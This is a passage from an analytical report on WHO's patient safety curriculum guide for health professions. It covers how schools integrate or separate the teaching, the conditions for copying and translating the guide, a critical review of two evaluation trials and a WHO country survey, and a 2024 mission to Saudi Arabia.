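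The teamwork session could use a case from Topic 4, in which a doctor runs to a cardiac arrest and shouts "Pads and 50 joules" at nurses who don't know what he means. Nobody clearly takes charge, and the patient dies. WHO recommends teaching students the medical procedure first, so that they can spend the debriefing on how they worked together. Nursing students should take part if the two schools can find a time that suits both.

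These sessions add up to seven hours per student over five years, but they take more of the teachers' time. If students do the simulation in groups of six, the school has to run it 20 times, which takes at least 30 hours of a tutor's time. The first-year lecture takes an hour and a half for the whole class. Using existing subjects has a large practical advantage because, if the school already runs emergency simulations, most of those 30 hours are already timetabled, and the main new work is writing the scenario and training the tutors.

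The timetable also has a serious weakness, because the school chose topics that were easy to place and left out human factors and learning from errors. Its students would practise hand hygiene without studying why people who know the rules forget them. Jeremy's case would introduce some ideas about error, but the school should probably add human factors (Topic 2) next, even though it needs its own slot.

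### Integration or a separate course

WHO considers integrating patient safety into existing courses the ideal way to teach it. Students learn each idea where they will use it and return to the subject repeatedly. A student who practises checking a patient's name while learning to take blood may come to think of the check as part of the procedure. Safety is harder for students to dismiss as a matter for managers when their surgery and pharmacology teachers teach it. Integration also lets a school begin without finding a free block in a full timetable.

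The main argument for a separate course is that someone is responsible for it. If 15 lecturers each have ten minutes of patient safety to teach, any of them can drop it when a class runs late, and the dean may never find out. WHO acknowledges that teaching becomes harder to coordinate as a school spreads it across more courses. A separate course needs fewer trained teachers, and it can cover subjects like human factors that don't fit anywhere else. It can also present the general ideas in order, before students meet them in particular clinical tasks.

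Farley and colleagues report that teachers in the field test who at first resisted the new material were often worried about their workload, and that integrating the material into existing courses helped with this. But integration also made patient safety less visible, so some schools preferred separate courses in the long run.

This finding deserves some weight because it goes against WHO's advice even though WHO ran the study and one of the study's authors, Agnès Leotsakos, helped to produce the guide. The evidence is still thin, because it comes mainly from interviews, and Farley and colleagues do not say how many schools changed their minds or whether students learnt more from either arrangement. They also report that many schools hoped eventually to teach all 11 topics and integrate them into the wider curriculum, so opinion among the 12 schools was divided.

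They also do not explain who had trouble seeing the subject. Students may not realise that a class on sterile technique is part of patient safety, but that might not matter much if they learn the technique. It matters more if the people who control budgets and timetables cannot see the subject, because they may decide the school doesn't need a teacher for it.

WHO offers a partial remedy for this second problem. It advises schools to record each element of patient safety and how they teach and assess it, in enough detail for an outside observer to find a session and watch patient safety being taught. Someone has to maintain this record as lecturers leave and courses change, so even a fully integrated programme needs a coordinator.

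Most schools would probably do best to combine a separate course with teaching in existing subjects, which WHO also allows. A short course could cover human factors, systems and error, while existing subjects cover infection control, procedures and medicines. The general ideas would then have a teacher and a visible place in the timetable, and students would still practise the clinical skills where they need them.

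### Copying, adapting and translating the guide

A school that follows this procedure will almost certainly change WHO's text. In its note on reuse, WHO (2011) sets different conditions for copying, adapting and translating the guide.

Universities and schools can copy the material for teaching without permission if they use it whole and don't change the wording or layout. These copies keep the WHO emblem, and a school may not put its own logo beside it. Any use outside teaching requires a form. The guide's copyright page is stricter, since it directs all requests to reproduce or translate WHO publications to WHO's publishing office, even for non-commercial use. A lecturer who read only the guide could therefore think that handing out a chapter in class required a form too.

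A school that changes anything in the guide must replace the WHO logo with an acknowledgement, whether it uses the whole book or only single topics or slides. Replacing a Spanish hospital with a local one counts as adapting the text, and so does correcting the wrong topic number for sterile precautions.

The logo is therefore a poor indicator of teaching quality. It shows that the words are WHO's, but a school can keep it while reading out unsuitable cases and has to remove it if it follows WHO's advice to write local ones. Removing the logo also doesn't fully separate WHO from other people's changes. If a lecturer puts a wrong drug dose into a case, students may still trust it because the guide is named as the source.

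WHO does not ask schools to submit adapted material for approval or to report that they are using it. This keeps the process simple for busy teachers, but WHO has no routine way to find errors in local versions or to collect good local cases for other schools. Checking the content is up to each school and its accrediting body, if it has one.

Translation is more tightly controlled. Universities need WHO's authorisation first, and there is a separate application form for translating the whole book. This gives WHO a chance to learn who is translating and to prevent duplicate work. But nothing in the note covers checking the finished text, so authorisation alone does not show that a translation is accurate.

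Some of the cases also have other owners. One in Topic 4, about a misreported blood test for paracetamol, came from the United Kingdom's National Patient Safety Agency. The agency's notice allows health-care organisations to reproduce the case for educational, non-commercial use, but it doesn't mention universities or adaptation. The agency closed in 2012, so a cautious school wanting to adapt the case would first have to find out who now holds the rights. Using an event from its own hospital would be simpler.

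## What the two trials of the guide found

WHO told schools to evaluate their patient safety teaching and arranged two evaluations of the guide itself. In the Aberdeen evaluation, Patey and colleagues studied the 2009 edition in 10 medical schools. In the WHO field test, Farley and colleagues studied the 2011 edition in 12 schools that train nurses, midwives, dentists or pharmacists.

Both teams questioned students before and after the teaching, but neither had a control group of similar students who did not take the topics. Students in both trials felt they had learnt a good deal. Only the field test included factual questions to check this. The share of correct answers doubled, but only to about one in five. Neither team followed students onto the wards to see whether they treated patients more safely.

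### The schools that took part

WHO recruited 13 medical schools for the Aberdeen evaluation and asked each to teach at least four topics within a year. Topic 1, on what patient safety is, was compulsory, and each school chose the others. Three schools withdrew because they could not finish in time. The other ten were in Argentina, Australia, Ethiopia (two schools), India, Israel, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These schools had about 40 to 240 students in each year.

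Only five of the ten schools taught and evaluated four topics. Two returned no data on Topic 1, which all ten had agreed to teach. The schools had volunteered and were in regular contact with WHO and the researchers, so an ordinary school would probably move more slowly. Two of the ten were new medical schools and a third was already revising its whole curriculum. Patey and colleagues accept that these three may have found it easier to add a subject.

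More than three schools may have started piloting the guide and then stopped. In September 2009, *Putting safety on the curriculum* listed ten schools that were already piloting it. Three of them (Cardiff, Hawassa in Ethiopia and Manitoba in Canada) are not among the ten that returned data. Patey and colleagues do not name the three schools that withdrew, but two were in Africa and one was in the Americas, so Cardiff was not one of them.

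Two of the ten schools had an interest in the outcome. Sydney's medical school employed Merrilyn Walton, the guide's lead author, and Aberdeen was teaching from the guide while its own staff evaluated it. Patey and colleagues list both schools, but to keep results anonymous they identify each school there only by a random number, so readers cannot check whether the findings hold without these two.

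For the field test, WHO chose two schools in each of its six regions, again from volunteers. It started with 14, and two withdrew because of their academic timetables. Gondar University in Ethiopia and Del Salvador University in Argentina had also taken part in the Aberdeen evaluation. WHO had intended to have three schools for each of four professions, according to *Évaluation du Guide pédagogique de l'OMS pour la sécurité des patients*, an information note on the planned test. Instead, seven schools taught nursing students, five taught dental students and three taught midwifery students, with some schools covering two professions. Only one taught pharmacy students, so the field test provides very little evidence about pharmacy.

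WHO also required each school to obtain ethical approval, appoint a coordinator, hand out and collect the surveys, and make its teachers and managers available for interviews. A school that agrees to all this is probably better organised than most and more interested in patient safety.

According to WHO's *Patient safety guidance and tools / Education and training*, there were also "numerous complementary test sites". Farley and colleagues report results only for the 12 main schools.

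### What the researchers asked

The Aberdeen team matched its questionnaires to the topics. For Topic 1 and Topic 5 (learning from errors), students rated their own knowledge and attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5, just before the teaching and one or two months after it. The team had used both questionnaires in earlier research.

For clinical risk, infection control, invasive procedures and medication safety, the team wrote short clinical scenarios and asked students how they would behave. These questionnaires used psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions drive what they do. Three things influence an intention: the person's attitude to the action, the subjective norm (what they believe others expect of them) and their perceived control over the action.

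Suppose a student sees a surgeon about to examine a wound with unwashed hands. Her attitude is whether she thinks speaking up would do any good. Her subjective norm is whether she believes her tutors and colleagues would want her to. Her perceived control is whether she feels able to say something and thinks the decision is hers to make. A class might make her more confident, but if she still believes her tutors would disapprove, she might still intend to keep quiet.

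The team measured students' intentions instead of their behaviour because it had little more than a year and no practical way to watch students at work in nine countries. This was a reasonable choice, but a student can easily state a good intention on a form. The scenarios were also new, and the team did not have time to test them thoroughly before the study.

For the other five topics, which include human factors and teamwork, students filled in a single questionnaire after the class. They said whether the aims were clear, whether they had learnt something useful and whether the topic came at the right point in their degree.

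In the field test, WHO reused many of Aberdeen's questions about attitudes and added a knowledge test. WHO staff wrote two to four factual questions on each topic, and the guide's lead author reviewed them. Students answered only the questions on topics their school had chosen. WHO also interviewed coordinators, teachers and managers, mostly by telephone.

A total of 1,410 students completed the first survey and 1,036 completed the second. WHO did not match each student's two forms, so Farley and colleagues could only compare the two groups' averages. They considered the groups similar enough in region, school and profession for a valid comparison.

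### What students thought they had learnt

Eight schools in the Aberdeen evaluation returned questionnaires on Topic 1, 449 from before the teaching and 315 from after it. Students rated their own knowledge low before the teaching, and significantly higher afterwards at every school that returned both sets. In the field test, the share of students who rated their knowledge of patient safety at 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 19.2% to 56.3%. For knowledge of how to report an error, the share rose from 21.4% to 49.2%.

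These increases were large and appeared in different professions and on several continents, so it is safe to believe that students finished the classes feeling better informed. But students who have just had a class on error are likely to say they know more about it, and the earlier tests of medical trainees showed how badly people can judge the gaps in their own knowledge of the subject.

The Aberdeen results for Topic 5 look equally good, since students' ratings of their knowledge rose on every question. However, the number of schools this finding covers is unclear. Patey and colleagues give it as two in their table of response rates, five in the results and four in the discussion of limitations.

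The correct number of schools is probably five. The results list the number of forms for each of five schools (12, 337, 3, 104 and 48), a total of 504. The table that gives the number of schools as two has the same total, with 341 forms from before and 163 from after.

The breakdown also shows that one school supplied two-thirds of the forms, all from fifth-year students. Each student could return at most two forms, so a school needed a year group of about 170 to produce the 337 forms. Only Aberdeen, Sydney and Maulana Azad Medical College in New Delhi had year groups that large. So there is a fair chance that most of the evidence on this topic came from one of the two schools with an interest in the result.

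Students' views of the workplace changed much less. After Topic 1, they still thought it would be hard to tell others about an error they had made and expected nurses to criticise them for mistakes. They became slightly less worried about criticism from doctors, which was the only significant change across the nine questions about safety at work. The students may have been right about what would happen to them, so these results don't necessarily mean the teaching failed.

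Some of the field test's figures on attitudes are hard to interpret. Farley and colleagues combined the questions into four groups and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a "top response" on every question. In the group on the safety of the health system, students could give a top response by agreeing that medical error is common, but also by agreeing that it is unusual for patients to get the wrong drug. Farley and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores for any question, so it is not clear that the rise in this group's score from 28.0% to 41.0% was an improvement.

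Farley and colleagues also give two different starting scores for personal influence over safety, which covers things like confidence in speaking up. The starting score is 28.0% in the text but 38.0% in the table, while the final score is 55.9% in both. The 38.0% figure is more plausible because the table shows that most of the individual questions started between 34% and 76%. If it is correct, the score rose by about 18 percentage points instead of 28.

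### Weak effects on intentions

The Aberdeen team's scenarios produced less impressive results than the self-ratings.

| Topic | Schools | Forms before | Forms after | Did intentions improve? | Other improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Clinical risk | 1 | 159 | 143 | Yes | Know-how and confidence, in one of two scenarios |
| 9. Infection control | 3 | 93 | 73 | No | Know-how, attitude, subjective norm and confidence |
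| 10. Invasive procedures | 1 | 24 | 24 | Yes | All other measures |
| 11. Medication safety | 1 | 37 | 32 | No | Confidence only |

Patey and colleagues conclude that the teaching had a limited effect on what these questionnaires measured. They point out that most students already had good intentions, which left little room for improvement. They also suggest that the questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough, or that the scenarios did not fit what each school had taught. Any of these explanations could be true, but a measure on which students score highly before the course is a poor test of whether the course works.

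The field test had the same problem with questions about students' personal attitudes to safety, such as whether dealing with their own errors would be part of the job. Before the teaching, 93.9% of students gave a top response, and 95.3% did afterwards, which was not a significant change.

The most interesting result in the table is that students felt more able to take the right precautions against infection after the class, but no more in control of whether they would take them. In a discussion group at one school, six fifth-year students said they had often seen staff ignore hand hygiene rules, including staff who had attended the training. The students thought pressure of work was one reason. Their account fits the guide's own hand-washing story.

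The response rates make all the Aberdeen figures less certain. They ranged from 26%, for the second questionnaire on infection control, to 88%, for the first on clinical risk. Patey and colleagues estimated these rates from the number of students enrolled, because they didn't know how many had attended each class. For Topic 5, the rate fell from 62% before the teaching to 30% after it. If the students who completed the second form were the keenest, the average would have risen even if nobody had learnt anything.

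The team could have checked this by comparing each student's two answers. Patey and colleagues list among their methods paired t-tests, which make that comparison. However, they do not explain how they matched the forms, and elsewhere they describe comparing the groups' average scores before and after teaching.

The questionnaires that students filled in only once recorded their opinions of the classes. For human factors, 322 students at five schools gave an average of 3.77 out of 5 when asked whether their knowledge or skills had improved. For teamwork, 134 students at two schools gave an average of 3.04, which is almost exactly neutral. Many students may have felt that they already knew how to work in a team, or the classes may not have been very good. With only two schools, we can't separate the effect of the topic on the score from the effect of the teachers.

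### The test of knowledge

In the field test, the average share of correct answers to the factual questions rose from 10.7% to 20.8%. This is the best evidence that students learnt something from the guide, because a student cannot score well on factual questions just by feeling confident.

Both figures are very low. A student with 12 questions would have gone from just over one correct answer to about two and a half, while guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options would get about three right on average. The questions may have asked for something harder than choosing from four options, or WHO may have counted blanks as wrong. Schools complained that the questions were difficult, and Farley and colleagues accept this as the reason for the low scores.

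The results by topic vary a great deal:

| Topic | Students before | Correct before | Students after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 508 | 11.5% | 424 | 22.4% |
| 2. Human factors | 45 | 1.5% | 116 | 9.2% |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 37 | 5.4% | 19 | 29.8% |
| 4. Teamwork | 324 | 10.2% | 176 | 20.6% |
| 5. Learning from errors | 226 | 12.1% | 156 | 7.1% |
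| 6. Clinical risk | 138 | 30.0% | 131 | 27.7% |
| 8. Engaging patients and carers | 103 | 0.5% | 74 | 10.1% |
| 9. Infection control | 268 | 11.9% | 179 | 46.9% |
| 10. Invasive procedures | 307 | 15.6% | 231 | 38.1% |
| 11. Medication safety | 325 | 7.7% | 290 | 14.1% |

Topic 7, on quality improvement, is missing because no school taught it. All the changes were statistically significant except the small drop for clinical risk.

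The mix of topics also changed between the two surveys. More students answered the questions on human factors after the teaching than before, while the number who answered those on teamwork fell by almost half. If the second survey had more answers on the easier topics, the average would have risen even if students had learned nothing.

The change in the mix of topics does not explain the rise in scores. Weighting both sets of scores in the table by the number of students who answered on each topic after the teaching gives an average of about 11.6% before the teaching and about 23.1% after it, so the score still doubles. These averages differ slightly from the published ones because they count a student once for each topic instead of once overall.

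Much of the rise comes from infection control and invasive procedures. Without these two topics, the same calculation gives an increase from about 11% to 17.6%, which is still a clear improvement but no longer a doubling.

Another possible explanation, that weaker students dropped out, cannot by itself account for the overall rise. Before the teaching, 1,074 students had a test score, and after it 904 did. Even if all 904 had also been in the first group, and the 170 missing students had all scored zero, the remaining students would have averaged about 12.7% before the teaching, still far below 20.8%.

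Dropout alone could almost explain the gain in teamwork. If the 148 students missing from the second survey had all scored zero on the first, the rest would have started at about 18.8%, compared with 20.6% after the teaching. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how weak the evidence from a single topic is when so many students drop out. Infection control and invasive procedures still show clear gains under the same assumption.

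The check has a weakness, because many students answered only the second survey. The number who answered the questions on human factors rose from 45 to 116, so at least 71 had no earlier score. If a school with stronger students returned only the second survey, its results would look like an improvement. Farley and colleagues could have ruled this out by asking students to write the same private code on both forms.

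### Infection control and learning from error

Students improved most on infection control, which is not surprising because it is a concrete subject with fairly settled answers. Nursing and dental students are also likely to learn about it in other classes and on placements, so some of the rise from 11.9% to 46.9% may have come from the rest of their training. Other training may also explain some of the improvement on invasive procedures. A control group would have been most useful for these two topics, which account for much of the overall gain.

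The share of correct answers on learning from error, which is central to the systems approach, fell from 12.1% to 7.1%. In the same survey, the share of students who felt they knew about the types of error rose from 20.3% to 51.1%. These figures cover different groups, because every student rated their knowledge but only those who took Topic 5, on learning from error, answered its test questions. Even so, they are a good reason not to accept the self-ratings as a measure of learning.

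Dropout could explain this fall. Seventy fewer students had a score after the teaching than before it. If those 70 had averaged about 23% on the first test and the others had learnt nothing, the average would have fallen by the same amount. Losing one high-scoring group because its school did not return the second survey might have been enough. The questions may also have been badly written, or a single class on slips, lapses and mistakes may have left students more confused.

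Farley and colleagues report the fall in their results but do not explain it. They leave it out of the abstract and the discussion, where they mention the gains in infection control and invasive procedures. A school that read only the discussion would not learn that scores had fallen on one of the guide's main topics.

### Teachers and their choice of topics

The evidence from teachers is thinner than WHO's overview of the 2011 edition suggests when it describes the earlier guide as "highly valued for its structure and content by both educators and students". Patey and colleagues received completed general questionnaires from only five tutors, all at one school. Tutors at four schools commented on individual topics, seven of them on a single shared form, and three lead tutors gave interviews. Most of the questions for students were about patient safety or the classes, not the structure of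 the guide, which they may never have seen.

The few tutors who replied liked the guide. All five at one school found it useful and said the material was easy to teach. Four of them had received training first, and most already knew the topics. The lead tutors praised the advice on how to teach and used the cases mainly as models for finding local ones. The replies are consistent, but tutors who disliked the guide had less reason to reply.

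Human factors caused the most difficulty. Two of the three lead tutors said it was particularly hard to prepare their colleagues to teach it, because the subject was new to them. One had brought in local experts, another reported needing a psychologist, and the third planned to ask the university's human factors scientists for help the following year. The 12 tutors who filled in a questionnaire on the topic were generally positive, although seven had never taught it before. This suggests that tutors can manage the class once someone has trained them.

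In most of the Aberdeen schools, the lead tutor or a small group of colleagues taught the topics as separate modules. The evaluation therefore tested the guide with the teachers who were keenest to use it. It provides little evidence about what happens when a school spreads the topics across many courses, as WHO recommends, and depends on teachers who did not volunteer.

Unfamiliarity was also a problem in the field test. Teachers found the slides and case studies the most useful parts of the topics, but had some trouble using the articles and references. Dental schools had the most difficulty with the guide, which is unsurprising given its focus on hospitals.

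Schools in the two trials chose rather different topics. In the Aberdeen evaluation, the most popular after the compulsory Topic 1 were human factors and learning from errors, but Patey and colleagues did not ask why. In the field test, far more students took medication safety, teamwork and invasive procedures than human factors. Before the teaching, only 45 students answered questions on human factors and 37 on systems. Choosing topics that staff could teach probably favoured the clinical subjects.

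Quality improvement did worst overall. The only data on it are 85 questionnaires from two schools in the Aberdeen evaluation. The students who took it gave it reasonable marks, averaging 3.79 out of 5 for improving their knowledge or skills. Neither trial provides evidence on whether the guide can teach students to measure and improve care.

### How far to trust the results

The biggest weakness of both trials is that neither measured practice. Farley and colleagues explain that they lacked the time and resources to do so, and that schools had only just begun to use the guide. Many of the teachers they interviewed said it was too early to know whether students would work differently. This is fair for a first study, but a ministry that adopts the guide to reduce injuries to patients is still assuming, without a test from either trial, that knowledge will change behaviour and that the change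 in behaviour will reduce harm.

The Aberdeen team tried to follow students for longer, with little success. It offered schools postcards on which students could leave an email address, but only a few came back, all from one school. No school returned the questionnaire that asked students to look back on the teaching some months later. Neither tutors nor students posted on the online discussion board that the external reviewers had suggested.

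Patey and colleagues mention that when they followed up a similar, earlier course a year after teaching it, only students' knowledge and their sense of control over safety were still significantly better. Improvements in attitude measured a month or two after a class may therefore not last.

WHO could fairly easily have included a control group in the field test, because it expected schools to start at different times over about four months. It could have surveyed students at the later schools when the first schools began and again just before their own teaching started. Any improvement between those two surveys would have shown how much students were learning from their other courses or from seeing the same questions again. The surveys before and after teaching used identical test questions, so some students may have remembered them and looked up the answers.

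Language also limits the results. The Aberdeen team couldn't translate its questionnaires, so it accepted only schools whose students could answer in English. Patey and colleagues recognise that some students may have misunderstood the questions and that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The schools in the field test also worked from an English guide, and at least one request came in for a Spanish version. A student working in a second language may score low on a hard test partly because of the English. Part of the later improvement could then come from learning terms such as "near miss".

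Farley and colleagues argue that their findings are more reliable than these problems might suggest, because coordinators, teachers and managers gave strongly consistent answers, which reduces the risk of self-reporting bias. Their agreement is not very convincing, because all three groups worked at schools that had volunteered for the project and had similar reasons to call it a success. The test scores are a better defence, since they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the guide.

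They also point to the care taken with the data. WHO gave schools clear instructions, trained the people who entered the answers and checked the entries for errors and duplicates. Interviewers sent their notes to interviewees for correction. These steps make clerical mistakes less likely, but they cannot make up for the missing control group or the unmatched forms. Farley and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 schools may not represent others, and that the study's design leaves it unclear how much the statistically significant gains matter in clinical practice.

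WHO's role is a further reason for caution. It funded the Aberdeen evaluation, though Patey and colleagues worked at a university and state that the views are their own. WHO was much more involved in the field test, where its staff wrote the test, conducted the interviews, entered the data and wrote the article. There is no sign that they hid anything, and they published the table that shows the fall for learning from error. But an outside team might have given that fall more space and would probably have been slower to conclude that the study "documented the effectiveness" of the guide.

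Independent support for the guide is hard to find even in the wider literature on teaching patient safety. *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, a systematic review, recommends the 2009 edition as an evidence-based resource for developing a curriculum, but two of the review's authors, Mingming Zhang and Bruce Barraclough, declare that they belonged to the WHO working party that developed that edition.

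## Translations, national programmes and how many countries teach patient safety

Some governments adopted the guide before there was better evidence for it than the two trials. Of the 108 countries that completed a WHO survey of member states in 2022 and 2023, about 18 said they had adopted or adapted the guide nationally. About 22 said that patient safety was in the undergraduate curricula of all their health professions, whether or not they used the guide. Health ministries reported this information about their own countries, and it doesn't show what students are taught in class.

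### What counts as adoption

An early count put downloads of the guide at more than 1,000 in the first six months. This shows interest, but some lecturers may have downloaded the guide without reading it, and the count excludes anyone who got a copy from a colleague. In February 2015, the web page for WHO's *Multi-professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* asked people to report that they had downloaded it, so that WHO could track its use. The replies would mostly have come from enthusiasts and wouldn't have shown whether anyone taught a class with it.

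A translation is better evidence of serious interest, because someone has to pay for it and check hundreds of pages. It also removes an obstacle, since the schools in both trials had to work with English material. But a country can translate the guide and never use it.

The two trials are better evidence of use, since they document classes at 20 institutions, but those institutions volunteered. A national requirement can reach schools that would never volunteer, as long as somebody checks that they comply, because a school could otherwise satisfy the ministry by adding a line to a course outline.

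Whether the teaching lasts is the hardest thing to find out, because someone has to check years later. The closest evidence comes from Gondar and Del Salvador universities, which took part in the Aberdeen evaluation and later joined the WHO field test. But the field test was another WHO project with its own coordinator and surveys, so we can't tell whether the topics became a normal part of the timetable.

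### Translations

WHO launched the 2011 edition in Manila on 19 October that year, with the Philippines Alliance for Patient Safety among its partners, and planned launches in all six of its regions, according to Scoop's *WHO's patient safety curriculum guide for health educators* (2011). By February 2015, WHO's website offered the guide in three more languages. WHO's *Global patient safety report 2024* (2024), which presents the survey results, includes two further translations among its country examples.

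| Language | Who produced or offered it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Spanish | WHO offered all three on its website | By February 2015 |
| German | Charité, Berlin's university hospital | 2018 |
| Mongolian | Mongolia | By 2023 |
| Persian (presumably) | Iran | By 2023 |

Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health foundation, also hosts a Portuguese text about the 2011 edition. The text lists WHO as its author but may be a summary rather than a full translation.

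Mongolia started its first six-month training course in patient safety in 2022. Iran had translated the guide but, according to WHO, still had to integrate the material into the curricula of the different professions.

The German edition, Charité's *Mustercurriculum Patientensicherheit der Weltgesundheitsorganisation*, came out seven years after the English one. In the foreword, Michael Ewers and Yvonne Lehmann of Charité's Institute of Health and Nursing Science write that the laws, licensing rules and exam regulations for the health professions in Germany, Austria and Switzerland did not consistently include patient safety. Schools also had few regular classes in which students from several professions studied it together. The guide already existed in many other languages, and Ewers and Lehmann hoped a German version would prompt schools to act.

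WHO gave Charité the rights, a commercial company translated the English text, and the institute edited it. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, funded the project, and the patient safety organisations of all three countries supported it. Even when the source material is free, a translation needs money and a willing institution, which may be why German speakers waited so long.

The German editors accept sole responsibility for the translation's quality and accuracy, and the English version prevails if the two differ. In practice, teachers who use the translation are unlikely to compare it with the English line by line.

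The German title, *Mustercurriculum*, means "model curriculum", which sounds more like a finished syllabus than "curriculum guide" does. The contents are the same, so German-speaking schools still have to build their own courses from them.

### The global action plan and the survey

The Global Patient Safety Action Plan 2021–2030, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2021, gave the guide more official backing. One of the plan's seven objectives concerns the education, skills and safety of health workers.

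Under this objective, the plan recommends that countries adopt the guide nationally. It also recommends teaching patient safety in undergraduate, postgraduate and in-service training, with an emphasis on different professions learning together, and making patient safety skills a condition of professional licences. These recommendations are not binding, but the Assembly asked WHO to report on progress every two years from 2023 to 2031, so WHO had to find out what countries were doing.

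WHO opened its survey in October 2022. It asked each health ministry to nominate an official, who rated the country on 175 criteria as fully met, partially met, not met or not applicable. WHO invited all 194 member states, of which 141 started the survey and 108 submitted it.

### What the 20% figure means

WHO's main figure for education is that 20% of the 108 countries have "incorporated a patient safety curriculum in education programmes or courses for health care professionals". The detailed results suggest that this counts only countries that have included patient safety in the undergraduate curricula of all health professions, though the wording could also cover a country that teaches it only to nurses. Another 53% have included it for at least one profession. The share of countries that teach patient safety to undergraduates is therefore 20% if every health profession must be covered,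 or 73% if one is enough.

The 73% figure is probably closer to what most people mean when they ask how many countries teach patient safety, but it doesn't show how much the teaching varies between professions. Nursing curricula include patient safety most often, in 67% of countries, while those for audiologists, optometrists and practitioners of traditional medicine include it least often. The 20% figure is a better measure of the multi-professional teaching that WHO wants.

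WHO also scores countries out of 100 for patient safety in education and training, and the average is 50. This looks much better than 20% because a country gets half the points for each criterion it partially meets. Many countries had only started, so the average doesn't mean that they were halfway to teaching patient safety to every health worker.

The 20% figure is about whether students learn patient safety at all, so it does not show how many countries use the guide. A country can teach the subject well from its own material. For example, English health bodies developed their own patient safety training for all National Health Service staff, including those who never meet patients.

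WHO counted adoption of the guide separately. It found that 17% of the countries had adopted or adapted the guide nationally and that 45% were working on it. The rest had not started or gave no information. Most of the countries that had adopted it were high-income or upper-middle-income.

Of the countries that had fully included patient safety in both undergraduate and postgraduate education, 65% had also adopted the guide and 35% had not. WHO suggests that the guide can make it easier to include the subject. It may well have helped, but the numbers are small. At most about 22 countries had full undergraduate curricula, so the 65% represents no more than about 14 countries. A ministry that cares about patient safety is also likely both to adopt the guide and to include the subject in education, and the same official answered both questions.

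### How far to trust the ministries

WHO acknowledges that the officials' answers may be too favourable because they were not anonymous. It asked for reasons and, where possible, verifiable evidence, but the quality of the evidence varied. WHO says it did not see significant over-reporting for most countries. This is mildly reassuring, although curriculum rules submitted as evidence do not show that lecturers follow them.

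National answers can also hide large differences within a country, as WHO warns for federal states and countries with many private hospitals. This warning applies at least as much to education, because a ministry may not know what each university teaches.

High-income countries were also more likely to answer. WHO's chart shows that 43 of the 61 high-income countries answered (70%), compared with 65 of the other 133 (49%), although WHO describes the response rate among high-income countries as "marginally higher". Richer countries generally reported more patient safety education, so 20% is probably too high for the whole world. If none of the countries that didn't answer taught patient safety to all their health professions, the true figure would be about 11%.

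The answers about teachers are another reason for doubt. In its chapter on education, WHO reports that only 10% of countries had enough specialised patient safety trainers, though its summary gives 14% for sufficient training capacity. Even 14% is only about 15 countries, so at least seven of the 22 or so that claimed to cover every health profession must have been short of trainers. If the figure is 10%, at least half of them were. These countries may have patient safety in the curriculum without enough people to teach it properly.

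### National requirements in high-income countries

Singapore based its National Outcomes Framework for Medical Graduates on the guide, according to WHO, and evaluates doctors in specialist training on whether they can manage patients safely. Switzerland included parts of the guide in the core competencies for medical education but left each institution to write its own curriculum. Sweden adapted the guide and assessed whether it would work in the Swedish health system.

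Australia is a less convincing example. WHO credits the guide with influencing health education there and reports that all undergraduate and postgraduate health courses include patient safety. But Australians wrote the guide and took most of its topics from an Australian framework, so many of these courses might have included patient safety anyway.

In Germany, a national catalogue lists the patient safety competencies that doctors need to get a licence. WHO reports that reforms for other health professions will take these competencies into account. This suggests that the problem Ewers and Lehmann described was less serious for doctors than for nurses or midwives. WHO does not claim that their translation changed the rules, and this evidence does not show that it did.

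Licensing is a powerful way to make schools teach a subject, because students will avoid a school whose graduates cannot get licences. But only 13% of countries in the survey had made patient safety competencies part of licensing and relicensing. Another 21% were working on it, and 57% had not started.

The European Union had already found that recommendations alone may achieve little. In 2009 the EU's Council recommended that member states promote patient safety training for all health professionals and for managers. Four years later, low compliance led an EU group to start work on new recommendations, according to the Patient Safety and Quality of Care Working Group's *Education and Training in Patient Safety*. Most EU countries are wealthy and have well-established medical schools, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the low compliance.

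### The mission to Saudi Arabia

When a WHO team went to Riyadh in May 2024 to support use of the guide in undergraduate courses, it found that patient safety teaching was still patchy, even though Saudi Arabia had given the subject more political attention than most countries. The country hosted a ministerial summit on patient safety in Jeddah in 2019, put it on the agenda when it led the G20 in 2020, and has a national Saudi Patient Safety Centre. A Saudi medical school had also been one of the ten in the Aberdeen evaluation.

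WHO (2024) describes the four-day mission in a report prepared with the Saudi Patient Safety Centre and the Saudi Commission for Health Specialties. Deans, vice-deans and teachers took part, and WHO states that all the health colleges in Saudi universities were represented.

On the first day, speakers explained why patient safety education matters and introduced the guide, and WHO held a focus group with health educators. On the second day, WHO held six more focus groups with staff from different disciplines and interviewed students online. The staff then spent a day comparing their own curricula with the guide. On the last day, four groups discussed how to fill the gaps, win political support, work with partners and teach the professions together.

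The main finding was that patient safety was not explicit in the curriculum. Participants said the teaching was "scattered" and came in "bits and pieces". One said that students learn most aspects of patient safety when they reach the hospital, and the students said they had learnt the concept only after graduating.

Participants said that their courses covered learning from errors, infection control, invasive procedures and medication safety well. The last three are the guide's clinical topics, which schools would probably teach in some form even without the guide. Coverage of quality improvement was again weak in every discipline.

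Nursing was ahead of the other professions in teaching patient safety. Its students learnt about human factors and the basics of patient safety early in their degree, through lectures, clinical skills classes and case-based work. But nursing teachers said that nobody measured how well the teaching worked and that the country had no national assessment of patient safety skills.

Participants disagreed about when to teach patient safety. Many wanted a separate module in the foundation year. One objected that foundation-year students would not know enough about clinical work, and proposed teaching and testing the subject in the clinical courses instead. Schools elsewhere have also disagreed about whether to teach it separately or as part of other courses.

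WHO made five recommendations:

1. integrate patient safety into all health curricula;
2. improve teaching and cooperation across professions;
3. raise awareness of patient safety, particularly among patients;
4. create a culture in which staff report errors;
5. strengthen leadership in patient safety.

Only the first comes with detailed instructions for changing a curriculum. The instructions begin with the guide's procedure for finding and filling gaps, except that schools also label each part of their courses with the matching topic. Schools should then add a compulsory course that all the professions take together and include patient safety in exams. This would satisfy both sides of the disagreement about timing but would need more teaching time than either side had asked for.

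The other recommendations are much vaguer. The mission produced a long list of good ideas, including a national action plan, centres of excellence, mentoring, awareness campaigns and the use of artificial intelligence in diagnosis. It did not rank them or set a timetable, so a small college may not know where to start. WHO suggests setting up a task force to decide which actions come first and when.

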